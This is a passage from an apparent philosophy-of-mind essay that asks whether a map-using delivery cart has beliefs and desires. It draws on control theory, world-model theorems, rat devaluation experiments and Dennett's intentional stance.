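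If a regulator varies its response to the same state, either the outcomes differ, which raises their entropy above what it could be, or they stay the same, which makes the variation pointless. The theorem therefore establishes only that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Such a fixed rule from states to responses is a homomorphism in a loose sense, since several states can share a response, and Conant and Ashby called it a model.

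The model can be trivial. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) observe in *General agents contain world models*, the rule may assign the same response to every state. If the cart ran on rails, the best and simplest rule would be to do nothing on every floor, and that rule would count as a model of the building. Entropy also measures how consistent the outcomes are, not how good they are. A cart that uses the wrong setting on every slope hits the wall every time, so its entropy is 0 and it counts as being as good a regulator as a cart that never hits the wall. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original paper does not strictly prove the claim in its title, because the proof covers only regulators without needless complexity. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly, as *Verifying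 Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes, and no cart or rat does.

### An integrator and a constant pull

The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out in 1976, gives more. Integral action on the cart shows how it works. The worn wheel's pull d is the same in every interval, so it obeys the rule

d_next = d.

The running total S grows by the latest drift:

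S_next = S + y_next.

Once the cart is back on the centre line and stays there, y is zero and the second rule becomes S_next = S. The pull follows the same rule because it is constant. With no error coming in, the total keeps producing a constant correction, which cancels the pull. Without the total, the correction would disappear when the error did.

The total does not fully correct other patterns of pull. Suppose the wheel gets steadily worse and the pull grows by 0.1 cm in each interval. The correction m·S must then grow by the same amount. With m = 0.1, S has to grow by 1 cm each time, and since S grows by the drift, the cart settles 1 cm off centre. To remove that error, an engineer can add a second total that sums the first. When the drift is zero, the first total stays constant and the second rises in a straight line, as the pull does. Correcting a pull that swings back and forth would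 require a part that swings at the same frequency.

In general, suppose a controller works from the error alone and removes it completely for every disturbance of some kind, even when its gains are slightly off. The controller must then contain a part that can generate disturbances of that kind. Francis and Wonham proved this for linear systems. The condition on the gains matters because the open-loop cart's fixed correction also cancels a 2 cm pull exactly, until the pull or the steering changes.

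The word "model" has some meaning here, because the controller reproduces a pattern in the world. But the pattern is only that the disturbance is constant, and feedback has to supply its size. The total does not distinguish a worn wheel from a parcel loaded on one side, and no part of it corresponds to a corridor.

### Beliefs from the observer's side

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect this kind of model with another, in which an observer interprets a machine's states as beliefs about the outside world. Virgo and colleagues then proved a good regulator theorem for models of the second kind, using very few assumptions. Time moves in steps and nothing happens at random. The agent counts as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay forever within a range that the observer has chosen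 as good.

A thermostat illustrates what the theorem provides. Suppose the good range is 19 to 25 °C, and the room warms by 2 degrees a minute with the heating on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 20 or below and off at 23 or above. If the room starts at 20 with the heating on, its temperature goes to 22, 24, 23, 22, 21 and back to 20. The heating is on at 20 and at 22 on the way up, and off for the rest of the cycle.

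An observer can therefore attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heating is on, it believes that the room is at 20 or 22, and when the heating is off, that the room is somewhere from 21 to 24. These beliefs change consistently. A person who knew that the room was at 20 or 22 with the heating on would expect 22 or 24 a minute later. A reading of 22 keeps the heating on and a reading of 24 turns it off, and in both cases the thermostat's resulting belief includes the actual temperature. The person may forget details between readings but must never rule out the true temperature.

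Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can find beliefs like these for it, and that the converse also holds. The proof is short because the beliefs just redescribe the success. To say what the thermostat believes in a given state, the observer lists the temperatures that occur with that state while regulation is working. Even a doorstop qualifies, since it has a single state and a single unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the positions in which all goes well. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and call such models trivial, unlike those of a detective who changes state with every clue.

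They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different ones. So their theorem cannot show that a thermostat contains a map, and the thermostat's two-position switch has no parts that could correspond to the parts of a room.

### What competent behaviour reveals

The theorem by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind is about what an agent must have learned, regardless of who is observing it. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to another state. The phrase has many other uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous.

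The surroundings must have finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other, and the probabilities must not change. The agent receives goals with up to n successive steps. On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of each probability P with an error no larger than

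√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose, for example, that a sticking door at B opens on 70 per cent of attempts. An experimenter could extract the cart's estimate of this rate by letting it pursue either of two goals. For the first, the cart must turn left and then try the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times. For the second, it must turn right and then try the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times. When k = 6, the first goal has a 35 per cent chance of success and the second 65 per cent, so a competent cart turns right. When k = 7, the first goal has a 62 per cent chance, so the cart turns left. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the cart or trying the door. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals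 of 10,001.

Richens and colleagues also show that an agent does not need such knowledge if its goals concern only the result of its next action, because a single policy can then be optimal whatever the probabilities are. In an experiment with 20 randomly connected states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely, as long as the agents did well on average over long goals.

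This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but part of its strength comes from the assumption about competence. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that as goals get longer, a suboptimal agent that acts only on the present state will eventually do worse than any fixed δ allows. They propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, which might show that the cart knows the door at B well but has poor knowledge of a lift it never uses. The test takes the true probability as an input, so it can check the cart's knowledge against the building but cannot replace a survey.

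*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. Cifuentes points out that the best agent in his proof makes only one informed choice, at the start, and then wanders at random until it has tried the door often enough. It only has to calculate which goal is more likely. If the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the actual state of the world, it may need no knowledge of the world behind its observations.

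None of these theorems shows that the second condition for a map is met. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every goal would satisfy all their assumptions. The experimenter could work out from its entries how often the door opens, just as a clerk could work out the layout of the building from the cart's 640 entries. In both cases the entries contain the information, but it is the experimenter or the clerk who turns it into a map.

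### Does a governor represent speed?

If behaviour cannot show whether a system has a map, the answer depends on which internal states count as representations. The dispute has centred on the Watt governor. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor controls a steam engine without representing anything, and that the mind may work in the same way. The governor's arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and the angle of the arms matches the engine's speed only once both have settled. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve has to respond to the speed and the arms carry that information to it. Tonneau thinks the two were probably using different conceptions of representation.

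Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that a state needs more than a useful correlation to count as a representation. Anyone who claims that a state is a representation must explain how it serves as one in the workings of the system, a demand he calls the job description challenge. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates this demand with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. A description of hormones and filtering tubes may explain the filtering perfectly well without using the word "representation".

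Ramsey thinks that states which merely respond to something and pass the effect on fail the challenge. The firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger, and its designer put it there for that reason, yet it does not represent the trigger. By this standard the governor's arms are merely a relay. A structure passes the challenge if it stands in for something else while the system solves a problem. Ramsey illustrates the contrast with two mindless cars on an S-shaped road. The first works by feedback, with a rod that turns the steering wheel the other way when it is pushed inwards. In the second, a rudder runs along a groove shaped like the road and the front wheels turn with it, so the car could take the bends without sensing them.

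Morgan denies that this is a real distinction. He argues that once the two notions are spelled out, whatever satisfies one satisfies the other. The governor makes this argument hard to dismiss. Its angles widen as speed increases, so the order of the angles matches the order of the speeds, and the valve depends on that match. Morgan also finds structural representations in plants, whose internal clocks keep time with day and night. A plant's clock resembles the integrator, except that it reproduces a daily cycle instead of a constant. If the governor and the plant both have maps, having a map does not make a system special.

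But the governor's arms have only one angle at a time, and nothing in the governor relates that angle to the others. The match between angles and speeds appears when an engineer tabulates many settings. By contrast, the groove's bends all exist together, as do the five corridors in the cart's map, so the route program can compare A–B–G with A–C–G while the cart is still at A. Morgan grants that thinking about absent things, as in memory and imagination, requires something richer than a structural match. The cart's route planning is a small step towards this.

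### Which machines have maps

The engineer's test for a stored goal has a counterpart for maps, which is to change one part of the structure and see whether behaviour changes as if one part of the surroundings had changed. If the map's entry for A–B is changed from 10 to 25, the cart switches to the route through C on trips between A and G in both directions, but it still goes through B if C–G is closed. No single change to the 640-entry table has all these effects.

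| System | What matches the surroundings | Does it have a map? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doorstop | Nothing, unless an observer supplies it | No |
| Thermostat or Watt governor | One reading at a time | No |
| Steering with integral action | The pattern "constant" | No, only a model of the pull |
| Plant's clock | The pattern of day and night | No, only a model of the cycle |
| Cart with 640 entries | The table as a whole, but no part for each corridor | No, though a clerk could draw one from it |
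| Ramsey's car with a groove | The bends of one road | Yes, of that road |
| Cart with a list of corridors | Junctions, connections and lengths | Yes |

The groove and the list both qualify, but the list is more useful because it has entries for corridors that the cart has never used. The groove has bends only for the road the car is on, so it offers no alternative if a tree falls across that road.

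Rats probably use a stored map, as the cart does. Their detours suggest that they can apply what they learn about one path to another, and their place cells respond to locations and affect the rats' behaviour. It is unclear whether rats can combine what they have learned into a route they have never taken, as the cart does whenever somebody closes a corridor.

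## Belief and desire as the work done by a map and a goal

A map helps an animal only if the animal has a reason to go somewhere. Premise 3 of the no-mystery argument is that the cart's map and stored goal together do the work that belief and desire do in an animal or a person, and premise 4 is that whatever does this work is a belief or a desire. We can't judge either premise without knowing what that work is.

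### A map by which we steer

In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey who wrote about the driftwood) described belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". He had explained how we steer three years earlier, in a proposal quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2018): people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they desire, so their desires and opinions together determine what they do. Ramsey knew that psychologists had given up this theory, and offered it only as a useful approximation.

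Ramsey's beliefs come in degrees, which small differences in behaviour can reveal. For example, someone who will walk 120 yards out of her way to ask for directions is probably less sure of the road than someone who will walk only 100. The cart could have degrees of belief too. Suppose its map gives B–G a probability p of being open, and it can find out only by driving to B. If the corridor is open, the cart reaches G in 20 metres. If not, it returns to A and takes the route through C, whose length we can call L. The average distance is then

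20p + (20 + L)(1 − p) = 20 + L(1 − p).

Going through C from the start takes L metres, so trying B is shorter on average when p is greater than 20/L. In the actual building L is 30, so the cart should try B only if p is more than two-thirds. An observer who varied L and found that the cart switched routes at L = 25 would conclude that p was 20/25 = 0.8. This conclusion assumes that the cart is trying to reach G and keep the distance short.

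In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), the philosopher David Armstrong based a general theory of mind on the causes of behaviour. He held that the concept of a mental state is mainly the concept of a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Science can then discover which states bring the behaviour about, and Armstrong thought they would turn out to be states of the brain. He thus defined mental states by what they do before looking for what does it, and premises 3 and 4 follow the same order.

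In his chapter on the will, Armstrong treats a purpose as an "information-sensitive mental cause". Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, gives the example of a desire for a drink, which causes someone to fetch a drink and normally goes away once he learns that he has one. Armstrong required information about the current situation to reach the mental state that drives the behaviour, so his purposes closely resemble the feedback systems of the 1940s.

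Godfrey-Smith argues that Armstrong's formula fails for beliefs, because no belief has its own characteristic behaviour. Two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may behave completely differently. Even on a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, one of them may answer wrongly because she suspects a trick or thinks the money would corrupt her. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had raised this objection against behaviourists in the 1950s. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who stood in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance. If Johnson wanted to get wet, his belief that it would rain would have kept him standing there bareheaded.

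Armstrong saw part of the difficulty. He compared perceiving something to acquiring a key to a door that one may never open. Godfrey-Smith thinks this comparison gives up the original formula. By 1973 Armstrong had adopted Ramsey's idea of belief as a map, and Godfrey-Smith reads him as accepting that it needed a different kind of analysis.

The cart shows why the map is an improvement. No particular behaviour corresponds to an entry on its map or to the letter in its memory, because each turn depends on the map and the goal together. Godfrey-Smith allows an exception for a few desires directed only at acts, such as the desire to shut one's eyes. Similarly, the cart could carry out an order to sound its horn without using its map.

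### Which way the correction goes

If belief and desire always act together, something else has to distinguish them. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he brings home margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and altering the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire should get the world changed to match it.

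The cart's map works like the detective's list, and its goal works like the shopper's. When the cart detects rubble in corridor B–G, which the map lists as open, the program corrects the map. When the cart is at A and the goal stored in memory is the letter G, the program moves the cart rather than changing the letter.

Armstrong's example shows the same contrast. As Stoljar points out, beliefs are sensitive to information too. If someone learns that he has no drink, he stops believing he has one but may go on wanting one. If he learns that he has a drink, he stops wanting to get one. Some desires continue after they are satisfied. A person who wants to be warm and learns that she is warm will normally want to stay warm.

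The cart's goal has very little of this sensitivity. A programmer could make the cart erase the letter when it arrives at G. But if the parcel fell off on the way, or somebody else had already delivered it, the cart would still go to G, whereas a porter who learned either fact would no longer want to go there.

### Rats that stop pressing

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or simply because food has followed pressing in the past. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished these possibilities in two experiments with hungry rats.

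The rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated strictly within each session. In the later stages, described by Perez and Dickinson (2019) in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, the experimenters took the lever away and paired one of the foods with stomach illness until the rats would no longer eat it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it produced nothing.

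Both groups had earned food by pressing and both had fallen ill after eating, so if past rewards alone drove the pressing, they should have pressed about equally. In both experiments the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. The test had to be run without food, because otherwise the rats could have learned at the lever that pressing now brought something disgusting. They must have combined what they had learned earlier about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Adams and Dickinson also checked, when the lever delivered food again, that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

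Perez and Dickinson attribute such behaviour to a desire for the food and a belief that pressing causes it. Experimenters usually call the procedure outcome devaluation, and they now often use a gentler version. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, for example, the mice had an hour of unlimited access either to the pellets they had worked for or to their ordinary grain, then five minutes with a lever that delivered nothing.

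### Habits

Three earlier attempts to find the effect had failed. Perez and Dickinson attribute the failures to how the rats earned their food. In the successful experiments, each press had a fixed chance of producing food. In the failed ones, food became available only after a varying interval, and the next press delivered it.

This affects what a rat can learn about its own influence. If one press in ten produces food, raising the rate from 30 presses a minute to 60 raises the yield from 3 pellets a minute to 6. With food available about once a minute, a formula that Perez and Dickinson give for interval schedules is

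Y = B/(tB + a),

where Y is the number of pellets per minute, B the number of presses per minute, t the interval in minutes and a a constant. With t and a both equal to 1, 30 presses produce 0.97 pellets a minute and 60 presses produce 0.98. The extra effort achieves almost nothing.

In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues matched rats on the two arrangements so that each press was equally likely to produce food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the rats whose presses had a fixed chance of success. The result was the same when the rats were matched on how often food arrived. Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal learns what its action achieves from the correlation between how fast it acts and how fast the rewards come. Where this correlation is weak, or after long practice, the animal acts from habit instead.

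In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) distinguishes goal-directed action from habit by whether the animal has a representation of the goal in memory when it acts. Two rats can therefore press the same lever with the same movements and earn the same pellets, although only one is pressing in order to get them, and the difference appears when an experimenter makes the pellets unpleasant.

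A companion test, contingency degradation, changes the connection between the action and the food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that the food starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts. An animal that has been tracking what its action achieves will then act less.

Chicks did badly on a related test by Wayne Hershberger, in which a food bowl retreated when they approached it and came nearer when they walked away. They kept running after it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended tests of this kind as a way to decide whether an animal has beliefs about its actions. Their critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, replied that the chicks might still believe that approaching brings food, because it did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is a fair point, since people also keep trusting methods that usually fail. But if an animal approaches food in the same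 way whatever approaching achieves, its behaviour is no evidence that it has such a belief.

### An out-of-date desire

Desires need some learning too. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking a sugar solution. The rats pressed less for the solution only if they tasted it again before the test. The illness had changed how the solution would taste to them, but their pressing reflected its old value until they tasted it.

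Robert Rescorla had found that rats did not need to taste a food again after it had been paired with illness to work less for it. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close an action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Immediately after drinking the solution, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

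So part of what we would call the rat's desire is a record of how good the food was when the rat last tasted it. This record can be wrong, and tasting the food again corrects it, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. The cart's letter is simpler because it records nothing about whether G is worth visiting.

### How the cart would do

For the cart, the closest equivalent of devaluation is a change of goal. Suppose it has made many trips from A to G through B, and an operator then replaces G with D. On the next trip the cart turns towards C at once, without first having to try the route through B. The 640-entry table would produce the same turn. A third cart, built to repeat whatever turn has led to a successful delivery in the past, would keep turning towards B, like a rat acting out of habit.

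| Change before the next trip from A | Cart with a map | Cart with 640 entries | Cart with a habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Towards B | Towards B | Towards B |
| Operator replaces G with D | Towards C | Towards C | Towards B |
| Porter radios that B–G is closed | Towards C | Towards C | Towards B |
| Porter radios that A–B is now 25 metres long | Towards C | Towards B | Towards B |

The first two changes correspond roughly to outcome devaluation and contingency degradation. They distinguish the cart with a habit from the other two, but they do not distinguish the map from the table. Passing both tests therefore shows that an animal's actions depend on a goal and on information about how to reach it, but not how the animal stores that information.

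The rat's success is also more impressive than the cart's, because the rat's own experience with the food changed what it wanted, whereas an operator rewrote the cart's goal. To match the rat, the cart would need a stored value for each destination and a program that lowered G's value after something bad happened there. These would not be difficult to add. The rat may not have anything elaborate in its head either. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that simple learned associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire. In one kind of theory, the thought of a goal calls to mind an action that has achieved it before.

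### The thermostat's beliefs

If so little machinery is enough, even a thermostat may have beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He wrote that a thermostat can believe that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, and can have the goal that the room should be all right. He agreed that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he thought doing so was legitimate, and useful as a very simple example of what ascribing beliefs involves.

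A thermostat meets more of the conditions given so far than one might expect. Its temperature reading changes to match the room, while its dial setting stays fixed and the thermostat changes the room to match it. A reading of 18 °C turns the heating on if the dial is at 25 and leaves it off if the dial is at 15, so the reading alone does not determine what the thermostat does. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that thermostats have beliefs must therefore name a further condition.

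In his essay *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett imagined improving a thermostat a little at a time. An ordinary thermostat could equally well control something other than a room, so its states have little to do with rooms or warmth in particular. He suggested giving it an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people could tell it how cold they were, and enough geography to conclude that it was probably somewhere cold when it learned that it was in Winnipeg in December. It could also do more than switch on a boiler, such as order fuel or check for draughts. Each addition leaves fewer things other than a house that the device could sensibly be regulating. Dennett thought that no particular addition would turn a mere thermostat into something that really represented its surroundings.

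The additions also change how the states work together. The ordinary thermostat compares one reading with one setting. The improved one may have a thermometer that reads 15 °C while it sees people in shirtsleeves and hears complaints about the heat. It needs some way to decide that the thermometer is broken, and no single reading determines what it does next.

### Beliefs that combine

Stephen Stich used this kind of combination as a test of belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), he observed that a person's beliefs can combine with almost any of their other beliefs to produce new ones, which is not true of much other information in the head. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also comes to believe that the rule holds, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule were stored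 only in the part of her brain that processes sentences, she would use it every time she spoke and never draw that conclusion. Stich did not count such isolated states as beliefs.

One such state is the running total that the cart's steering loop uses to cancel the pull of the worn wheel. A driver who believed that the wheel was worn might book a repair or choose shorter trips. But the route program never uses the total, so the total affects only the steering.

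Jerry Fodor emphasised a related feature of thought, which he and Zenon Pylyshyn called systematicity in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. The cart's map has this feature in a small way. If it can list A–B as 10 metres and A–C as 15, it can also list A–B as 15 and A–C as 10. Any entry can also combine with any other and with any goal, including in combinations that the programmers did not foresee.

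The map therefore passes Fodor's test within its own subject, but by Stich's standard it is nearly as isolated as the running total. A porter who learns that B–G is shut may conclude that the builders are in, that room B will be noisy and that this is a bad day to hold a meeting there, whereas the cart can derive only that some routes are unavailable. But human beliefs do not combine with complete freedom either. People often know two things for years without connecting them, and a rat may combine only what it knows about paths and food. It seems better to treat free combination as a matter of degree, with the cart near the bottom.

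### What to add to the cart

Premises 3 and 4 are hard to make true of the cart at the same time. If the work of belief and desire is only what a temperature reading and a dial do, the cart does it, but few people will agree that whatever does this work is a belief or a desire. If the work includes everything a person's beliefs and desires do, premise 4 is much more plausible, but premise 3 is false. A defender can avoid this difficulty by improving the cart, as Dennett improved the thermostat, until it does enough of the work to make both premises plausible.

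The improved cart would have several goals at once and, as Ramsey described, weigh each by its value and the chance of achieving it. Its experience would change those values. It would drop an errand when it learned that the errand had become pointless. Its map would be part of a larger store of information that it could use in pursuing any of its goals. This larger store is by far the biggest addition, but like the others it requires only more states with causes and effects.

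Armstrong would have added introspection to this account, because he thought purposeful thinking was logically impossible without it. Stoljar gives the example of a man who imagines two routes to a pub and rejects one because it leads past a logician he would rather not meet. Armstrong thought that in this kind of thinking, as in mental arithmetic, we must be aware of the stage we have reached to know what to do next.

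The cart's route program casts doubt on this. When it adds up A–B–G, it has to keep the subtotal of 10 metres after the first corridor, and that number affects the next step. But it keeps no further record that it is doing a sum and has reached 10. Stoljar objects that Armstrong's account conflates two interpretations of the phrase "information-sensitive mental cause". The cart is evidence that a process can be sensitive to its own current stage without containing a report about that stage.

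A critic may say that belief also requires consciousness. Armstrong's example of a long-distance driver counts against requiring it for every belief. After hours on a monotonous road, the driver "comes to" and realises that he has driven for miles without being conscious of it. Yet he has kept to the road, and perhaps even changed gear. Stoljar replies that the driver may have lacked only attention, in which case he was aware of the road throughout. But it would be strange to deny that the driver believed the road bent to the left when he steered round the bend, and people have many beliefs while fast asleep.

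Another possible requirement is awareness of one's reasons, which Butterfill discusses in *Two kinds of purposive action*. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether she hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver notice her and wait. Butterfill thinks that her running is purposive and that there are reasons for it, but that she need not be aware of them as reasons. He contrasts this with action that happens partly because the agent finds it reasonable. In his view, rats, dogs and infants act purposively without any sign of reflecting on reasons. If he is right, a cart that could not reflect on its reasons would lack something that people have, but it might still have the kind of beliefs and desires that a rat has.

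### The intentional stance

Dennett started from how we predict things, rather than from a list of missing parts. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) sets out his three strategies, using a chess computer as the example. From the physical stance, an observer predicts the machine's next state from its present physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as designed and works through the program. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Against a good chess program, the intentional stance is often the only practical method.

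In Dennett's view, a believer is simply any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He argued that this does not make belief depend on the limitations of the person doing the predicting. In his example, Martians are so intelligent that they can predict the stock market particle by particle, without ever thinking of anybody as a buyer or a seller. They would still miss patterns in human behaviour that we can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires, and that exist whether or not the Martians notice them.

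Beim Graben describes a laboratory curiosity that tests this view. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory scattered tiny nickel spheres on the surface of water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snakes. With a plastic bead as its head, a snake swam erratically, picked up loose spheres, and went faster as it grew. Journalists found it hard not to call the snake hungry, although the physicists could explain everything it did by magnetism and the flow of water.

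The intentional stance does let us predict that a hungry snake will pick up more spheres. Dennett admitted that the strategy can work a little even when we are sure it works for the wrong reasons. From this and similar remarks, beim Graben concludes that being predictable in this way is necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer. Dennett could also point out that the stance lets us predict little about the snake. We can tell in advance what the cart will do if somebody closes a corridor, moves its destination or gives it false information, but nobody would know what to count as false information for the snake.

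### Three pairings out of four

Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires is easier than inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. For example, a visitor might see the cart turn from A towards C, knowing that the map lists B–G as either open or closed and that the goal is either G or D.

| B–G on the map | Goal | Turn at A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | G | Towards B |
| Open | D | Towards C |
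| Closed | G | Towards C |
| Closed | D | Towards C |

The turn fits three of the four pairings. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) makes the general point that we can tell from behaviour what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

If the cart goes on from C to G, the visitor can infer that its goal is G and that its map lists B–G as closed. If it goes to D, its goal is D, but its map could list B–G as open or closed. To find out which, the visitor could bring the cart back to A and radio that A–C is closed. If the map lists B–G as open, the cart would take the 40-metre route to D through B, G and C. If the map lists B–G as closed, the cart would find no route and stay at A.

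But the visitor has considered only four pairings. The cart might instead have turned towards C because its map gave A–B a length of 25 metres. Or its goal might be something that always accompanies arrival at G, such as rolling over the mat outside the door. The doctoral dissertation *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) discusses this difficulty for the view that an agent has a goal if it persists until it reaches the goal and learns to get there faster. If a law of nature ties two results together, an agent that meets this definition for one meets it for the other, although it may want only one of them.

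### The stance made exact

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask how much an observer could infer about a system with unlimited evidence. Their observer knows the system's entire policy, meaning the probability of each action after every possible sequence of sensor readings and earlier actions. The observer then imagines an environment for the system, including a success signal that the system cannot detect. If no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was there and wanted that success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, since the system may be mistaken.

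Every system has at least one interpretation like this. A doorstop, for example, behaves as well as possible in an imaginary environment where success is guaranteed. An observer could instead require an environment in which the system's policy is the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every system whose behaviour involves no chance, and for no others. The observer can construct one by imagining that any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. Under this interpretation, the cart believes that it has to make exactly the turns it makes. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would ever be a useful way to explain anything.

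A cart that tosses a coin at A illustrates the result about chance. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always turning towards B and for always turning towards C. One of those fixed turns must therefore do at least as well as the coin, so tossing it can never be the only best policy.

This changes if the observer compares the cart only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose a cart without a memory comes to two junctions that look identical, and must go straight on at the first and turn at the second. A fixed rule makes it do the same thing at both, so it always fails. If it tosses a coin at each, it succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, the best it can do. McGregor and colleagues discuss a similar case from decision theory, the absent-minded driver.

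Attributed beliefs can also depend on the attributed goal. In another of their examples, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move and entering situation X. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y. It cannot tell X from Y, and each calls for a different second move. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should make the move that suits Y, because in X it has already succeeded. If the observer keeps the original goal, she must treat the agent as certain that it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. Alternatively, she can describe the same behaviour by rewriting the goal so that a success counts only if it is the first, and the agent's beliefs then follow the evidence.

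McGregor and colleagues welcome this freedom because they regard the intentional stance as something an observer chooses. They take no side on whether thermostats are truly agents, and study only what it means to treat something as if it were one. But they acknowledge that their framework lacks an important part of Dennett's idea. It identifies which attributions are permissible but does not measure which is the most natural or useful, so it cannot show that the stance suits a chess computer better than a doorstop. It also cannot separate beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

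### Opening the cart

A realist about belief, such as Fodor or Armstrong, can choose among the pairings simply by looking inside the cart. An engineer who opens it may find the letter G in one part of the memory and "closed" beside B–G in another, and she can change each in turn to confirm that it does what it appears to do. The visitor's evidence also fitted D, but on this view that is no more mysterious than a doctor sometimes needing an X-ray to choose between two diagnoses.

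Dennett thought a system's internal states matter, but he reversed the order of explanation. On his view, we first find that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, and then interpret some of its internal states as representations to explain why the stance works. If several interpretations predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

The two views give different answers about an unusual cart. Suppose each of the five corridors is a whole number of metres long, from 1 to 50, and is either open or closed. The building then has 50⁵ × 2⁵ = 10 billion possible states. An engineer numbers them in random order and stores only the current state's number in the cart. One table lists the corridor to take for each combination of number, place and goal, and another lists the new number for each combination of current number and message about a corridor.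 In every state this cart makes the same turns as the cart with a map, and it responds correctly to every closure and change of length, but no part of its stored number corresponds to corridor A–B.

On Dennett's view, the numbered cart has the same beliefs about the building as the cart with a map, since the same predictions work for both. Fodor would deny that it has any beliefs about particular corridors, because nothing inside it stands for them separately. Dennett could reply that such machines are possible only for tiny problems. A table that matched a person's behaviour over a lifetime would not fit into the universe, so anything as predictable from the intentional stance as a person must have a more compact arrangement inside. This is a good reason to expect structured representations in people and rats, but not in the numbered cart, whose table would fit on an ordinary disk. Premise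 4 leaves open whether the work of a belief is only to produce the right behaviour or also to produce it through separate parts that can combine.

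## What makes a map false and a goal missed

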